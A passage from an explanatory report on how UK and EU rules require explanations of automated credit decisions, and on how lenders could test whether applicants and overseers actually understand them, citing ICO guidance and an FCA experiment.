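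- *fairness*: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- *safety and performance*: what it did to make the system accurate and reliable
- *impact*: how it considered the effects on the person and on society

The list includes who is responsible, which people in the user studies had asked about. It also gives each type of explanation a purpose. For example, a rationale explanation should help people argue against a decision or change their behaviour to get a better result next time.

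Each of the six types of explanation can concern one decision or the way the organisation designed and ran the system. An organisation doesn't have to give everyone all six. It should consider who the explanation is for, such as an applicant, an employee who has to pass it on, or an auditor.

The ICO says the primary aim of an explanation is to justify a result to the person affected, and that explanations of fairness are partly meant to increase confidence in the system. Both aims could work against the self-employed applicant, who needs to know what caused a refusal that the lender can't justify, and who should have less confidence in the score.

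The ICO's *The basics of explaining AI* says that this guidance isn't a statutory code, and the law it is based on has changed. On 5 February 2026, new provisions replaced the UK GDPR's article on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026.

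### Could anyone test whether people understood?

Most of these duties imply something a person should be able to do after receiving the explanation. Researchers already use methods that could test whether the person can do it.

| Duty | Who explains to whom | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | The company that made the automated decision, to the person concerned | The employee states which data counted and picks out a change that would have led to approval |
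| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer, to the organisation using the system | The lender's staff name the groups for which the model is unreliable |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer and the organisation, to the overseer | The officer upholds correct decisions and overturns planted mistakes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation, to the person affected | The applicant states what the score decided and what the officer decided |
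| Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | The applicant names the factors that counted most against them |
| ICO guidance | The organisation, to the person affected | The applicant knows whom to ask for a review and gives a relevant argument |

None of these rules requires anyone to run such a test. Under the AI Act, developers of credit models even assess their own compliance.

Article 14 would be the easiest to test. A lender knows who its officers are, can test them repeatedly, and can mix applications with known answers into their work. It could then measure how often they accept wrong scores, which would be more informative than asking whether they are aware of over-reliance.

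Applicants are harder to test, because a lender may deal with each of them only once and can't make them sit an exam. It could first test its letters on volunteers, with a comparison group who received no explanation. But each person has a right to an explanation. If 80% of the volunteers understood a letter, one applicant in five might still not understand how to contest a refusal, and the lender would have to offer them something else, such as a conversation.

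Little direct evidence exists on what people understand from legally compliant explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) examines what experts think the GDPR requires of explanations and describes studies with users as necessary.

*Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports an online experiment by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK. The experiment compared different kinds of explanation for credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, others because its logic was flawed, and the FCA tested whether participants could identify the errors. The explanations they received wouldn't necessarily satisfy the GDPR or Regulation B.

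People welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025). However, listing the data the algorithm had used made incorrect data harder to spot, though it helped people challenge flawed logic, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions* by AFIA, an Australian finance industry association.

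This result raises doubts about laws like Colorado's, which depend on people noticing a wrong entry when they see the data. Real applicants may do better, because they know their own histories. A lender could test this by sending volunteers a draft letter based on their own details, with one entry deliberately wrong, and counting how many object.
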